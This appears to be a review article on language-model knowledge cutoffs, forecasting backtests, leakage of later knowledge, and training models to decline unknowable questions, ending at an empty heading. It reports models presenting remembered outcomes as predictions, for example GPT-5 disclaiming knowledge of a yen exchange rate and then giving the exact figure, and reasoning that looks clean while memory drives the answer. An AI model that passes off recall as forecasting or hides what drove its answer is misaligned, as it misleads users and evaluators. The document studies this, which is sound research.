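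Models' claims about what they know are informative. Within the same period, GPT-5 was 18 points more accurate on facts it claimed to know than on those it said it didn't know, and for GPT-4o the gap was 39 points. When a chatbot is deciding whether to search, GPT-5's caution wastes time and money on unnecessary searches but does little harm to the answer. Such caution is a bigger problem in backtests, because if a model disclaims an outcome it knows, its recall can be mistaken for a forecast.

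### Claims that outlast knowledge

Qian and colleagues define the end of knowledge as the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between the score from guessing and the model's own score for 2015 to 2020. Guessing scores 0.27, so a model that scored 0.80 in those years would have a threshold of about 0.54. They define the end of claims as the last quarter in which the share of claimed facts stays above half its 2015–2020 level.

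| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Model's own answer | Developer's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None published |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 stops claiming to know the answers at almost exactly the date when its accuracy falls close to guessing. Llama 3.3 70B goes on claiming to know them for seven quarters after its accuracy has fallen that far. Llama's overconfidence matters more than GPT-5's caution, because a model that claims to know a figure has no reason to look it up. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) reports that Amayuelas and colleagues had already found that models fail to hedge on events near their cutoff.

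The seven quarters partly reflect the kind of fact being tested. On Pęzik and colleagues' news questions, the same Llama model scored well until February 2023, the quarter in which its claims end in FinDendro. It seems to know what happened in 2022 in general but not that year's monthly economic figures. It may claim to know a figure because it knows other things about that year. Telling the model its cutoff would not correct this, because December 2023 is later than the end of either kind of knowledge.

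With a lower threshold, the gap for Llama stays at six or seven quarters, but the gap for GPT-4o jumps from one quarter to six, so the GPT-4o estimate is fragile. A model whose training data certainly end on a known date would be a good check on the procedure. Qian and colleagues tried 11 such models, built for historical research, but they have at most about 1.5 billion parameters and scored near chance both before and after their cutoffs.

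### One option for two cases

FinDendro cannot show whether a model separates events it missed from events that have not happened. All 231 controlled facts after GPT-5's boundary were already public when Qian and colleagues published the benchmark, and GPT-5 chose "I do not know" for each. It may have recognised that the figures existed and it had not seen them, or it may have treated them as still in the future. The predict prompt even puts the Federal Reserve's past decisions in the future tense. If the benchmark had included inflation for June 2027, the same option would have been right because the figure did not exist yet.

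Splitting the option in two would show the difference. A model could choose between "this figure is out, but I have not seen it" and "this figure is not out yet", with the present date in the prompt. If that date were in October 2026, GPT-5 should choose the first for June 2026 inflation and the second for June 2027. If it were in January 2026, GPT-5 should choose the second for both. A model could have an accurate sense of its own cutoff, as GPT-5 seems to, and still get these wrong.

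## Tests that ask a model to treat a past event as still to come

Most researchers measure how well a model forecasts by running a backtest, in which they ask it about events whose outcomes are already public and score the answers at once. They do this because asking about next year's elections would mean waiting a year for the results, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

### Settled events as stand-ins for the future

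Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that anything that happens after a model's training data ends counts as the future for that model. Backtests rely on this fact, which also makes unseen events and open outcomes hard for a model to tell apart. A model with data up to April 2025 cannot recall who became prime minister of Ukraine that July, so researchers can ask it to predict the name and mark the answer straight away.

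Chandak and colleagues used questions of this kind to train models as well as test them. They used other language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 questions, trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 on those questions, and tested the trained models on events from May to August 2025. The questions are in the future tense, although the articles behind them report what had already happened. One question is who "will be confirmed" as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 (the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko). A model that inferred from the future tense that an outcome was still undecided would be wrong about every question in the set.

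The method works only if the outcome is missing from the model's training data, because otherwise the test measures memory. That condition is hard to check. Alibaba, for example, gives no official cutoff for Qwen3. When Chandak and colleagues asked the models for their cutoffs, they got inconsistent dates, most often October 2023 or June 2024, and the models usually treated questions about 2024 as being about the future. Instead of relying on those answers, the researchers limited the final test to events after April 2025, when Alibaba released the models.

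### How outcomes leak into a backtest

Paleka and colleagues, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe ways a model can get the answer without forecasting it. One is an unreliable cutoff date. They tested a version of GPT-4o whose stated cutoff was October 2023. When they asked it for the date Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November.

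The model may have guessed the date rather than seen later news, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. Either way, the first reply is poor evidence of what the model could say about the meeting. The model had either denied knowing a date it knew, or it was guessing, and one line in the prompt was enough to change its answer from "no public record" to a report that the meeting had taken place. The researchers suggest leaving a gap of a few months between a model's stated cutoff and the first test event.

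The system prompt can also contain the answer. Paleka and colleagues cite a leaked prompt for Anthropic's chatbot, whose model had a cutoff of November 2024. The prompt reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025 and mentioned semiconductor export restrictions in 2025. Such notes help users, but they spoil a backtest on the events of that winter.

Sometimes the choice of question gives the outcome away. Suppose researchers in 2025 reuse a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because nobody could yet have confirmed a "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, had settled early in this way and needed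 no forecasting.

This gives researchers a reason to hide the real date from a model in a backtest, but a chatbot needs the real date to tell an event it missed from one that has not happened yet. A high backtest score is therefore weak evidence that a model would handle both kinds of event correctly in a product.

Search tools also leak later information into these tests. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked only for pages from before 2020. The results were full of American politics, which became strongly linked to that date only after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. One page had the wrong date, and the search engine probably ranked the others highly because its ranking reflected later information.

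### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

As cutoffs move later, there are fewer settled events that a new model has not seen. One way around this is to use older events and tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the FinCutBench team) tested whether this works.

Li and colleagues gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Of these questions, 201 were settled before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, in April 2024, and 276 after the latest, in January 2025. If the instruction worked, a model should do about equally well on the older questions, whose outcomes it had probably seen, and on the newer ones, whose outcomes it could not have seen.

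The instruction did not fully close the gap between older and newer questions in any of the nine models. Without it, the average Brier score was about 0.11 on the older questions and about 0.24 on the newer ones, where always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. Li and colleagues report that the instruction closed 48 percent of the gap, but their paper's overview diagram gives a score of 0.13 for the older questions with the instruction, which would mean that less than a fifth of the gap closed.

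The newer questions might have been harder. Li and colleagues checked this using forecasts that people made on Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question. People scored almost the same on both sets, with 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones.

That check leaves a problem with how far ahead the model has to forecast. If it really reasoned from January 2023, it would be looking up to 15 months ahead on the older questions and more than two years ahead on the newer ones, so it should do worse on the newer set. People on Metaculus didn't have this handicap, because they forecast when each question opened.

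A comparison on identical questions is more convincing. On questions about the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data run to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data end in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, they scored 0.23 and 0.21. Each model's score also got sharply worse at its own cutoff rather than at a shared date.

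The instruction closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, leaving differences in Brier score of 0.010 and 0.111 respectively. The original gap for business was therefore about 0.11, so the models had known a good deal about business too. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are harder to suppress.

They also asked the models to write out their reasoning, hoping this would keep them to the cutoff date. When the models already had the cutoff instruction, this changed their scores very little. GPT-4o checked the reasoning for facts from after January 2023 and agreed with a human reviewer on 94 percent of a sample of 36. About 98 percent of the reasoning contained no such facts, yet the models still did better on questions whose answers they had seen.

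The three models trained to reason at length had slightly cleaner reasoning than the other six (98.8 against 98.2 percent) but a larger gap in scores (0.097 against 0.067). Li and colleagues conclude that this training teaches models to build respectable arguments for answers they already have. With three models in one group and six in the other, the difference could have other causes. Either way, a model's reasoning is poor evidence that it made a forecast without using its memory.

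### Facts that depend on other facts

The best results for prompting come from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*. They wrote two prompts that tell a model its memory ends in a given year, and tried them on three kinds of knowledge:

- **Facts** (675 questions). With a cutoff in 2022, the president of the United States should be Joe Biden.
- **Word meanings** (303 questions). With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock and not an app.
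- **Consequences** (689 questions). With a cutoff in 2018, the Tokyo Olympics should take place in 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay them to 2021.

On average, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model succeeded on 82.5 percent of the facts and 70.0 percent of the word meanings, but only 19.2 percent of the consequences. They could leave out a later fact when asked about it directly, but mostly failed to leave out the pandemic when asked about the Olympics.

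Reasoning models did far better on consequences:

| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84% | 67% | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 90% | 57% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 75% | 14% |

These are the results for the first of the two prompts. The second gave a similar pattern.

The test is easier than a forecast in two ways. For facts and consequences, the model chose between only two answers, one for each date. For word meanings, the researchers counted a success if the model's definition in the test was closer to the old meaning than its usual definition, so a partial shift was enough.

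A model can also pass these tests by using its knowledge of what happened later. If the prompt is set in 2018, the model can answer "2020" for the Olympics because it knows that the pandemic came later and works out what people expected before it. That is good historical reasoning, but it depends on remembering the event that the model was told to forget.

### A date that brings memories back

In a backtest, researchers often tell the model that it is, say, September 2008 and ask it to reason from there. Jia, whose estimates of cutoffs appeared earlier, used HindsightBench to test what such a date does to a model's judgment. The benchmark has 258 monthly snapshots of the American economy from January 2005 to June 2026, each containing only figures published by that month. A model had to propose eight trading ideas for each month and state which way it expected prices to move. Jia varied only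 the information about the date:

- **Revealed:** the data, the date and background details that hint at the period.
- **Date only:** the data and the date, without those details.
- **Masked:** the data alone.
- **False date:** the data with a date 66 months away from the real one.

Jia measured pessimism as the share of ideas based on an expected fall in prices. The test compared 11 crisis months, from the financial crisis of 2008–2009, the start of the pandemic and the inflation of 2022, with the 36 calm months of 2013, 2014 and 2017. A model with no memory of those years should be more pessimistic about the crisis months only as far as the data justify it.

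The first column below shows how many percentage points adding the true date widened the gap between crisis and calm months. For the second column, Jia sorted the answers to the false-date prompts into crisis and calm months twice, once by the false date and once by the real one. A positive figure in this column means that pessimism followed the false date rather than the data.

| Model | Effect of adding the date | Pull of a false date |
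|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +38.3 | +49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +32.6 | +45.0 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | +41.6 | +30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +21.5 | +16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.7 | +0.8 |

The Llama figures are too close to zero to count as effects. Both effects were clear in all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three models from 2024 on which Jia could measure the effect of the date. When the date fell in a month after a model's measured cutoff, adding it changed the share of pessimistic ideas by no more than about 7 percentage points, which fits the view that the date works by bringing out what the model learned about the period.

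A model can be pessimistic about October 2008 without hindsight, because anyone who read a newspaper that month had reason to expect prices to fall. The date lets a model draw on what people knew then as well as on what came later, and Jia accepts that the effect need not involve recalling the actual outcome. The effect is still a problem for anyone who uses a date to make a model forget what happened, because the date prompted models to use more of their memory of the period, even when the data came from a different one.

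A strong model can work out the date even when the prompt leaves it out. When Jia asked GPT-5.5 to date the masked snapshots, it named the right year for every month before its knowledge cutoff. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 20 percent of them. A model may also remember an outcome without using it. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 70B recalled which way the market moved better than chance, but the date had no measurable effect on its trading ideas.

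### Calling a remembered answer a prediction

Qian and colleagues compared models' answers with their stored knowledge under the same kind of instruction. They gave the models FinDendro's predict prompt twice, the second time with an opening instruction to assume it was the last day of the previous month.

| Model | Claims to know, no date | Claims to know, dated | Correct, no date | Correct, dated |
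|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 68% | 45% | 38% | 41% |

When told a past date, GPT-5, Llama and GPT-4o almost never claimed to know the answer, but the date hardly changed how often any of the five models was right. Told that it was 31 January 2024, GPT-5 said it did not know the yen's average exchange rate for February and predicted 149.62 to the dollar. That was the exact figure, though one such answer could be luck.

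Luck does not explain the overall result. For facts from before its knowledge cutoff, GPT-5 labelled 99 percent of its dated answers as predictions, and 82 percent of those were correct. For facts from after the cutoff, 39 percent of its dated answers were correct. An investor who backtested GPT-5 on the earlier period would see what looked like excellent forecasts, nearly all labelled as predictions.

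The model was instructed to answer as it would have on that date, when the outcome was unknown. Choosing the label "I do not know the outcome" was therefore right for the role, and not quite the same as lying. But the figure it chose did not follow the instruction.

A more explicit prompt might have worked better, since "Assume that today is" leaves the model to infer that it should not use later knowledge. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models revealed less later knowledge when the prompt told them to use only information from before the date, and that this instruction worked better before the question than after it. But explicit instructions still left a gap in the tests by Li and colleagues, so phrasing alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

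### Training a model to criticise later knowledge

Ding and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning on good answers cannot teach a model to respect a cutoff date, because whether an answer is acceptable depends on the date as well as the facts. For example, "Elon Musk bought Twitter" is acceptable with a 2023 cutoff but not with a 2020 one. They therefore trained models to judge answers.

Each training example contained a question, a cutoff date and a candidate answer. GPT-5.4 wrote a short critique that pointed out any information in the answer that was not available by that date, and ended with a verdict of right or wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to produce these critiques. In the test, the models answered questions under a cutoff without writing critiques.

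One rule in the instructions to GPT-5.4 is that an answer may describe an event after the cutoff as scheduled, planned or expected, if people knew that at the time, but may not say that it has happened. The paper's example is a list of facts about the 2020 Olympics, written as of 1 January 2020. In the critique, the statement that the organisers had planned the opening ceremony for 24 July 2020 is acceptable, but the statement that the torch relay "began" on 26 March 2020 is not, because on 1 January that was only a plan. The relay did not in fact begin that day, because the organisers postponed the Games that week.

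The first test asked for the exact date of an event, such as the rescue of twelve boys and their football coach from a cave in Thailand, with the cutoff set 1, 14 or 30 days before it happened. The second asked for five facts about a topic as of a past date. The table gives the share of answers in the first test, and of individual claims in the second, that drew on later knowledge.

| Model and method | Event dates | Lists of facts |
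|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction only | 76.8% | 21.8% |
| with worked examples | 21.8% | 26.8% |
| with a self-check | 29.5% | 22.0% |
| fine-tuned on good answers | 35.5% | 20.8% |
| fine-tuned on critiques | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4, instruction only | 22.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, instruction only | 20.5% | 16.9% |

The fall from 76.8 to 0.8 percent does not show that the model compares event dates with the cutoff. All the questions about event dates were about events after the cutoff, and Ding and colleagues counted only how often the model gave the true date. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to everything would score 0, the best possible result. Ding and colleagues explain that "I don't know" is the only right answer to these questions, since nobody could have known the dates in advance. To show that the model compares dates, the test would also need questions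 about events before the cutoff, where "I don't know" is a wrong answer.

The lists of facts are better evidence because a model gets no credit for saying nothing. Claims that drew on later knowledge fell by about a third, and the share of claims that were accurate as of the cutoff rose from 61.7 to 66.2 percent. When the researchers replaced the critiques with ones that checked only whether a claim was true, the use of later knowledge rose back to 22.0 percent, so the improvement came from the attention to dates.

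The rule about scheduled events is close to what a chatbot needs, but it uses a single dividing date, while a chatbot in use has two, its training cutoff and today's date. For example, GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 has data up to April. If the dividing date is the cutoff, Wimbledon 2026 and Wimbledon 2027 both count as "scheduled", so the rule doesn't distinguish an event the model missed from one that is still to come. If the dividing date is today, the rule correctly treats only the 2027 tournament as a plan, but it gives no guidance on the 2026 one, which the model can only say has probably taken place.

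### What the word "prediction" is worth

If a model calls an answer a prediction because the prompt told it the date, the word is weak evidence that the model treats the outcome as open. FinDendro's results allow a rough estimate of how weak. Suppose a fact is equally likely to come from before or after GPT-5's knowledge cutoff. When the prompt asked GPT-5 to recall the figure and gave no date, it disclaimed knowledge of 46 percent of the earlier facts and all of the later ones, so an "I do not know" raises the chance that the fact is a later one from 50 percent to about 68 percent. When the prompt gave a date, GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of 99 percent of the earlier facts and nearly all of the later ones, so the same answer leaves the chance at about 50 percent.

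Smaller changes in wording also matter. When Qian and colleagues gave no date, GPT-4o claimed knowledge 13 percentage points more often when asked for a prediction than when asked for recall, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 15 points more often. One might expect a request for a prediction to make such claims less likely.

Where prompting partly worked, the instruction changed the models' answers as well as the label on the event. On business questions, the models tested by Li and colleagues gave answers nearly as uncertain as their answers about events they had never seen. In about 70 percent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 gave the Tokyo Olympics and similar events the dates people had once expected. In both cases, the evidence is in the answers. The written reasoning would not have helped a reader tell a business question from a political one, because almost all of it was free of later facts whether or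 not the forecast was.

DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the three reasoning models with the larger gap in the study by Li and colleagues. The likely explanation is that the two tasks differ. The Olympics had an official date before the pandemic, so a model that remembers that date can give it. For a question such as whether two countries will agree a ceasefire by January, there is no earlier official answer. The model has to estimate a probability, and its memory of the outcome can raise or lower that estimate without appearing in its reasoning.

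To find out whether a model treats an outcome as open, a researcher has to look beyond its wording, for example by comparing its accuracy on events before and after its own cutoff, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The wording of an ordinary chatbot reply may be more informative, because a user's question usually does not dictate a point of view as the prompts in these experiments did. All the outcomes were settled by the time of the test, so "this has not happened yet" was never true of the present, only of a date the researchers had chosen.

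## Tests on outcomes nobody could know

A model's forecast is poor evidence that it would recognise an open outcome if it may have read how the event turned out. Aggarwal avoided this problem by asking models about prices, sports results and rain on dates after their training data end, and by letting them reply that nobody can know. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, now in its second version. It comes closer than any backtest described so far to the choice a chatbot faces when it has the date, a search tool and a question about an event missing from its training data.

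### Answer, search or decline

Each prompt starts with a date, such as 13 February 2026, and gives the model the role of an assistant helping a client. It offers a web search that returns information up to that day, and warns that the search cannot return information about events that have not yet happened. The client then asks, for example, whether Bitcoin's closing price will be higher in 30 days than it is today. The model must choose one action:

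- **Answer:** give the client its best call on the direction, with a probability.
- **Search:** look for more information before answering.
- **Decline:** tell the client that the outcome is unpredictable and that no tool or analysis can reliably settle it.

This menu comes close to separating unseen events from open outcomes because each has its own right action, and the prompt states both the date and the limits of the search. But the test has no questions for which searching is right:

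| Case | Right action | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is in the prompt | Answer | Yes |
| Unseen event | Search | No |
| Open outcome | Decline | Yes |

The first set has 40 questions about whether a share will close higher ten trading days later. Three more sets have 24 questions each, on cryptocurrency prices 30 days ahead, the next match between two sports teams, and rain ten days ahead. Price movements over such short periods are close to coin flips. Aggarwal checked that about as many of the candidate prices had risen as fallen, then balanced the final sets exactly. This required knowing the outcomes, so the price questions are also backtests, with dates after every model's cutoff.

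For sports and rain, Aggarwal recorded no outcomes and assumed that nobody could predict them. The assumption is doubtful for rain, because the fullest version of the prompt included a probability of rain from a weather model, and such forecasts have some skill ten days ahead. A model that passed the "24%" on to the client may have done the right thing, as Aggarwal acknowledges, but the test counts that answer as an error.

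### More data, more answers

The prompts contained different amounts of data. Some had none, some gave the current value and an earlier one, and some had a full panel of figures like those on a trader's screen. The table shows how often twelve commercial and open models chose to answer:

| Data in the prompt | Shares | Crypto | Sports | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 9.1% |
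| Two values | 14.8% | 22.6% | 29.2% | 5.6% |
| Full panel | 54.0% | 34.7% | 36.8% | 55.7% |

The data did not justify the extra answers. For shares, the answers given with the full panel had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always saying 50 percent. When models put the chance of a rise at 55 to 65 percent, the price rose only 35 percent of the time, probably because the models tended to expect recent trends to continue and many trends reversed in that period. The models agreed with each other 90 percent of the time, so a few reversals would have worsened nearly all their scores.

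Searching can have a similar effect. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that tools that supply evidence, such as web search, made models severely overconfident. They attribute this to noise in the retrieved information. A model that searches for the result of next month's match will find previews and betting odds, which could encourage it to answer as Aggarwal's panels did.

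There were very large differences between models that the averages do not show. The next table covers crypto, sports and rain together, with the full panel, for 72 decisions per model. The last column counts replies that Aggarwal's software could not read.

| Model | Answer | Search | Decline | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
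| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.1% | 1.4% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.8% | 27.8% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.6% | 29.2% | 19.4% | 2.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 26.4% | 36.1% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.6% | 0% | 76.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4% | 25.0% | 55.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 16.7% | 13.9% | 16.7% | 52.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 16.7% | 52.8% | 23.6% |
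| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |

On average, the models answered 42 percent of these questions, declined 36 percent and ran a search on 15 percent. Capability did not predict the results, since Claude Haiku 4.5 never answered and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always did.

Aggarwal treats every search as a mistake, because no search can find a result that does not exist. This seems too strict for the sports and rain questions, where news of injuries or a newer weather report could improve a forecast. A model that searches for such updates understands the situation, whereas one that searches for the final score has mistaken an open outcome for an unseen event. The figures don't separate these two kinds of search.

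To check that the models could read the panels, Aggarwal also asked questions whose answers were in the panels, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The models declined none of these 864 questions and got all but one right. So confusion about the data does not explain the low rates of declining on unknowable questions, and the models that declined those questions were not simply refusing everything. However, reading a number from a prompt is easy, so the check cannot show whether the models that decline most would also decline harder questions that have answers.

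### Invented figures work as well as real ones

Aggarwal then tested whether it matters that the data are true. For 24 cryptocurrency questions, the same panel appeared in two versions, one with real figures and one with figures from an earlier date for the same currency, adjusted to be consistent with each other.

| Panel | Models chose to answer |
|---|---|
| Short panel, real figures | 24.5% |
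| Full panel, real figures | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators invented | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every figure invented | 36.8% |

According to Aggarwal's method section, the 24.5 percent rate comes from prompts with a short panel containing a price, its seven-day change and two indicators, although the summary describes it as the rate with no panel. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding figures to a short panel. In a separate test, seven models answered 0 percent of the time with no indicators, 5.4 percent with two, 32.1 percent with four and 50.0 percent with seven.

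Aggarwal concludes that models respond to authoritative presentation and not to information. The results fit that view but don't establish it. The models had no way to detect that the figures were false, so even a model that evaluated them carefully would have treated a convincing fake like real data. Content also had some effect on the answers. In the share questions, the models answered only 3.5 percent of the time when the panel described a different company, less often than when they had no data.

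The overall similarity in answer rates between real and invented data also depends heavily on models that did not react to the panels. Two OpenAI models and Gemma answered at least 88 percent of the time whatever the prompt contained, while DeepSeek, Qwen and two Grok models never answered. Most of the panels' effect comes from three Claude models, which answered 1.4 percent of the questions with the short panel and 40.3 percent with the full panel, whether its figures were all real or all invented. When only the six indicators were invented, they answered about 11 percentage points more often than with real data. Aggarwal cautions against generalizing the pooled rate to all frontier models.

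The paper treats two rates as equivalent if they are within 5 percentage points of each other. It calls this margin "pre-specified", but according to an appendix, Aggarwal chose it after seeing the estimate. That makes the margin less convincing than one fixed in advance, although a somewhat narrower one would have led to the same conclusion because the invented and real panels differed by less than a point.

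### Whether a cautious forecast is a mistake

A model could also forecast a coin flip by giving a 52 percent chance, which is reasonable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) starts from the view that part of the uncertainty about the future is irreducible, and that a model should ideally predict how large that part is. By this standard, "about even" is an adequate forecast for a coin flip and more useful than declining to answer.

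Much of the rise from 6.5 to 54.0 percent comes from answers like this. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50, models given the full panel answered 7.5 percent of the share questions. The average distance from 50 rose only from 4.7 points without data to 7.7 with the full panel. The change from "nobody can know" to something like "slightly more likely to fall" is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

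The choice still matters to the client, who asked for a direction and may act on it. Aggarwal argues that checking only the stated probabilities would miss the change in what the models do. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a similar gap between models' stated confidence and their actions in three other settings, including tool use. Neither a model's strength nor its calibration fully explained the gap, and the well-calibrated Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes acted less consistently than much smaller models.

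### Asking first whether anyone can know

In another version of the share test, Aggarwal told the models to decide, before acting, whether anyone could know the answer. With the full panel, they called the uncertainty irreducible 90 percent of the time. Across the prompts with no data and those with the full panel, they answered only 4 of the 910 questions they had called irreducible, or 0.4 percent. The instruction cut the overall rate of answering with the full panel from 54.0 to 10.2 percent. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6 percent, so the extra text alone does not explain the effect.

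Aggarwal takes this as evidence that the models already have the right judgment but do not use it when they act. A weaker reading is that the instruction itself prompts that judgment. In pilot runs, an explicit "unknowable" option, or a note that 50 means a coin flip, was enough to suppress the effect. Developers could use the instruction under either reading, and Aggarwal found no measurable harm on answerable questions.

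Work on other kinds of question somewhat supports the stronger reading. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) tested questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Just before each model began its reply, it calculated a score showing whether the model leaned towards answering or abstaining. On average, the score ranked answerable and unanswerable questions correctly 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable ones. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), models explore a scene and answer questions about the objects in it. In 37.4 percent of its attempts, Claude Opus noted that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. Guessing made sense there because the test awards nothing for declining a question that has an answer, whereas Aggarwal's prompts mention no scoring.

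### Training a model to decline

If models can make the judgment but do not act on it, further training might teach them to. Aggarwal fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 540 made-up cases. Most concerned dice, coins, jars, timers and calendars, and none concerned shares, cryptocurrencies or weather. Half of the unknowable cases came with a panel of figures that did not help answer the question, and each of these was paired with a case whose panel did answer it. Declining whenever there was a panel would have been wrong in the paired cases, so the model had to learn to tell whether the figures helped.

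An earlier version of the training worked except when a prompt offered both a search tool and a tempting panel. Such cases made up 9 percent of its training prompts. Raising their share to about a quarter and making the panels more realistic fixed most of the problem.

With the same prompts as before, the trained model never chose to answer any of the 40 original share questions, however much data the prompt contained. When the prompt contained two prices, though, it chose to search instead of declining on 27 of the 40. A second stage of training, on pairs of better and worse replies, reduced this to one. Aggarwal ran this test only on one trained model, before and after the second stage, and with 40 questions the true rate of answering could be as high as about 9 percent.

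Aggarwal measured transfer to the other domains as the percentage of unknowable questions a model declined minus the percentage of answerable ones it declined. A perfect model scores 100, and one that always or never declines scores 0. The test prompts were worded differently from the training prompts but built in the same way. Models from six separate training runs scored 62 to 100 on cryptocurrency, 83 to 100 on sports and 75 to 100 on rain. When Aggarwal removed the 24 training cases about sports matches and trained four more models, the sports scores stayed between 83 and 100, but the lowest cryptocurrency score fell to 46.

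### Tense as a shortcut

The trained model could have gotten those scores without judging whether the answers were knowable. In the crypto, sports and rain sets, every unknowable question contained the word "will" and no answerable one did. A model that declined every question about the future would score a perfect 100, but it would also decline questions with predictable answers, such as when next year's eclipse will start.

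Aggarwal therefore wrote 240 further questions in which tense and knowability vary separately:

| | Answerable | Unknowable |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 72 questions | 54 questions, such as whether a die that has been rolled and covered shows a 6 |
| Future | 48 questions, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour | 66 questions |

A model that relied on tense would decline the alarm questions and answer the ones about covered dice. The trained model declined none of the 48 answerable questions about the future and all 54 unknowable questions about the present, and a second training run gave the same result. This is good evidence that the model did not rely on tense. It could still have relied on words such as "fair", "hidden" or "covered", which often appear in the unknowable questions, but Aggarwal points out that the model also declined on the market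 panels, which have no such words.

Nobody can look up the result of the covered die, or of the covered coin described earlier, but a search will find the score of a match the model missed. In the training cases, searching was never the right action, even when the prompt offered it. A model trained this way may have learned to decline any question whose answer it cannot see, including questions about events it merely missed. Aggarwal did not test whether it had.

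### Where the training failed

The trained models did much worse when the prompt's fixed format allowed only a decision and a probability, with no room for reasoning. On the crypto, sports and rain questions, one run scored 54, 4 and −8 on the measure above, and another scored 0 on all three. A third still scored 83, 100 and 88, so the outcome depended on chance differences between training runs.

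The models trained on all 540 cases still rarely answered unknowable questions in this format. They mostly searched instead, and some declined questions they could have answered. Across all the trained models, accuracy on answerable questions was 89 to 99 percent with room to reason and 46 to 78 percent without. They gave an average confidence of 84 percent to answers that were right 57 percent of the time. This may be partly because the training examples contained only two probabilities, 10 and 90.

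The worst result came from one of the four models trained on the smaller set without sports questions. It answered all 48 of the crypto and rain questions it should have declined, with probabilities that were on average 18.5 points away from 50. That made it more overconfident than the original commercial models it was supposed to improve on, which averaged 7.7 points on the share questions.

Aggarwal argues that the ability to decline depends on having room to reason. The prompts for the 40 share questions fit this explanation less well than the paper suggests. They ask for a sentence of reasoning, but only after the decision and the probability, so a model that follows the format has already chosen before it explains its choice. The format may matter for some other reason, such as how closely it resembles the training prompts. The questions also differed between the formats, which Aggarwal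 says makes the effects of format and questions hard to separate completely.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which tested this kind of training on the larger Qwen3-14B, distinguishes getting better at choosing which questions to answer from abstaining reliably on a new set of questions. The move from dice to share prices is a success of the second kind, but it did not hold when the layout of the reply changed.

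### The questions the test lacks

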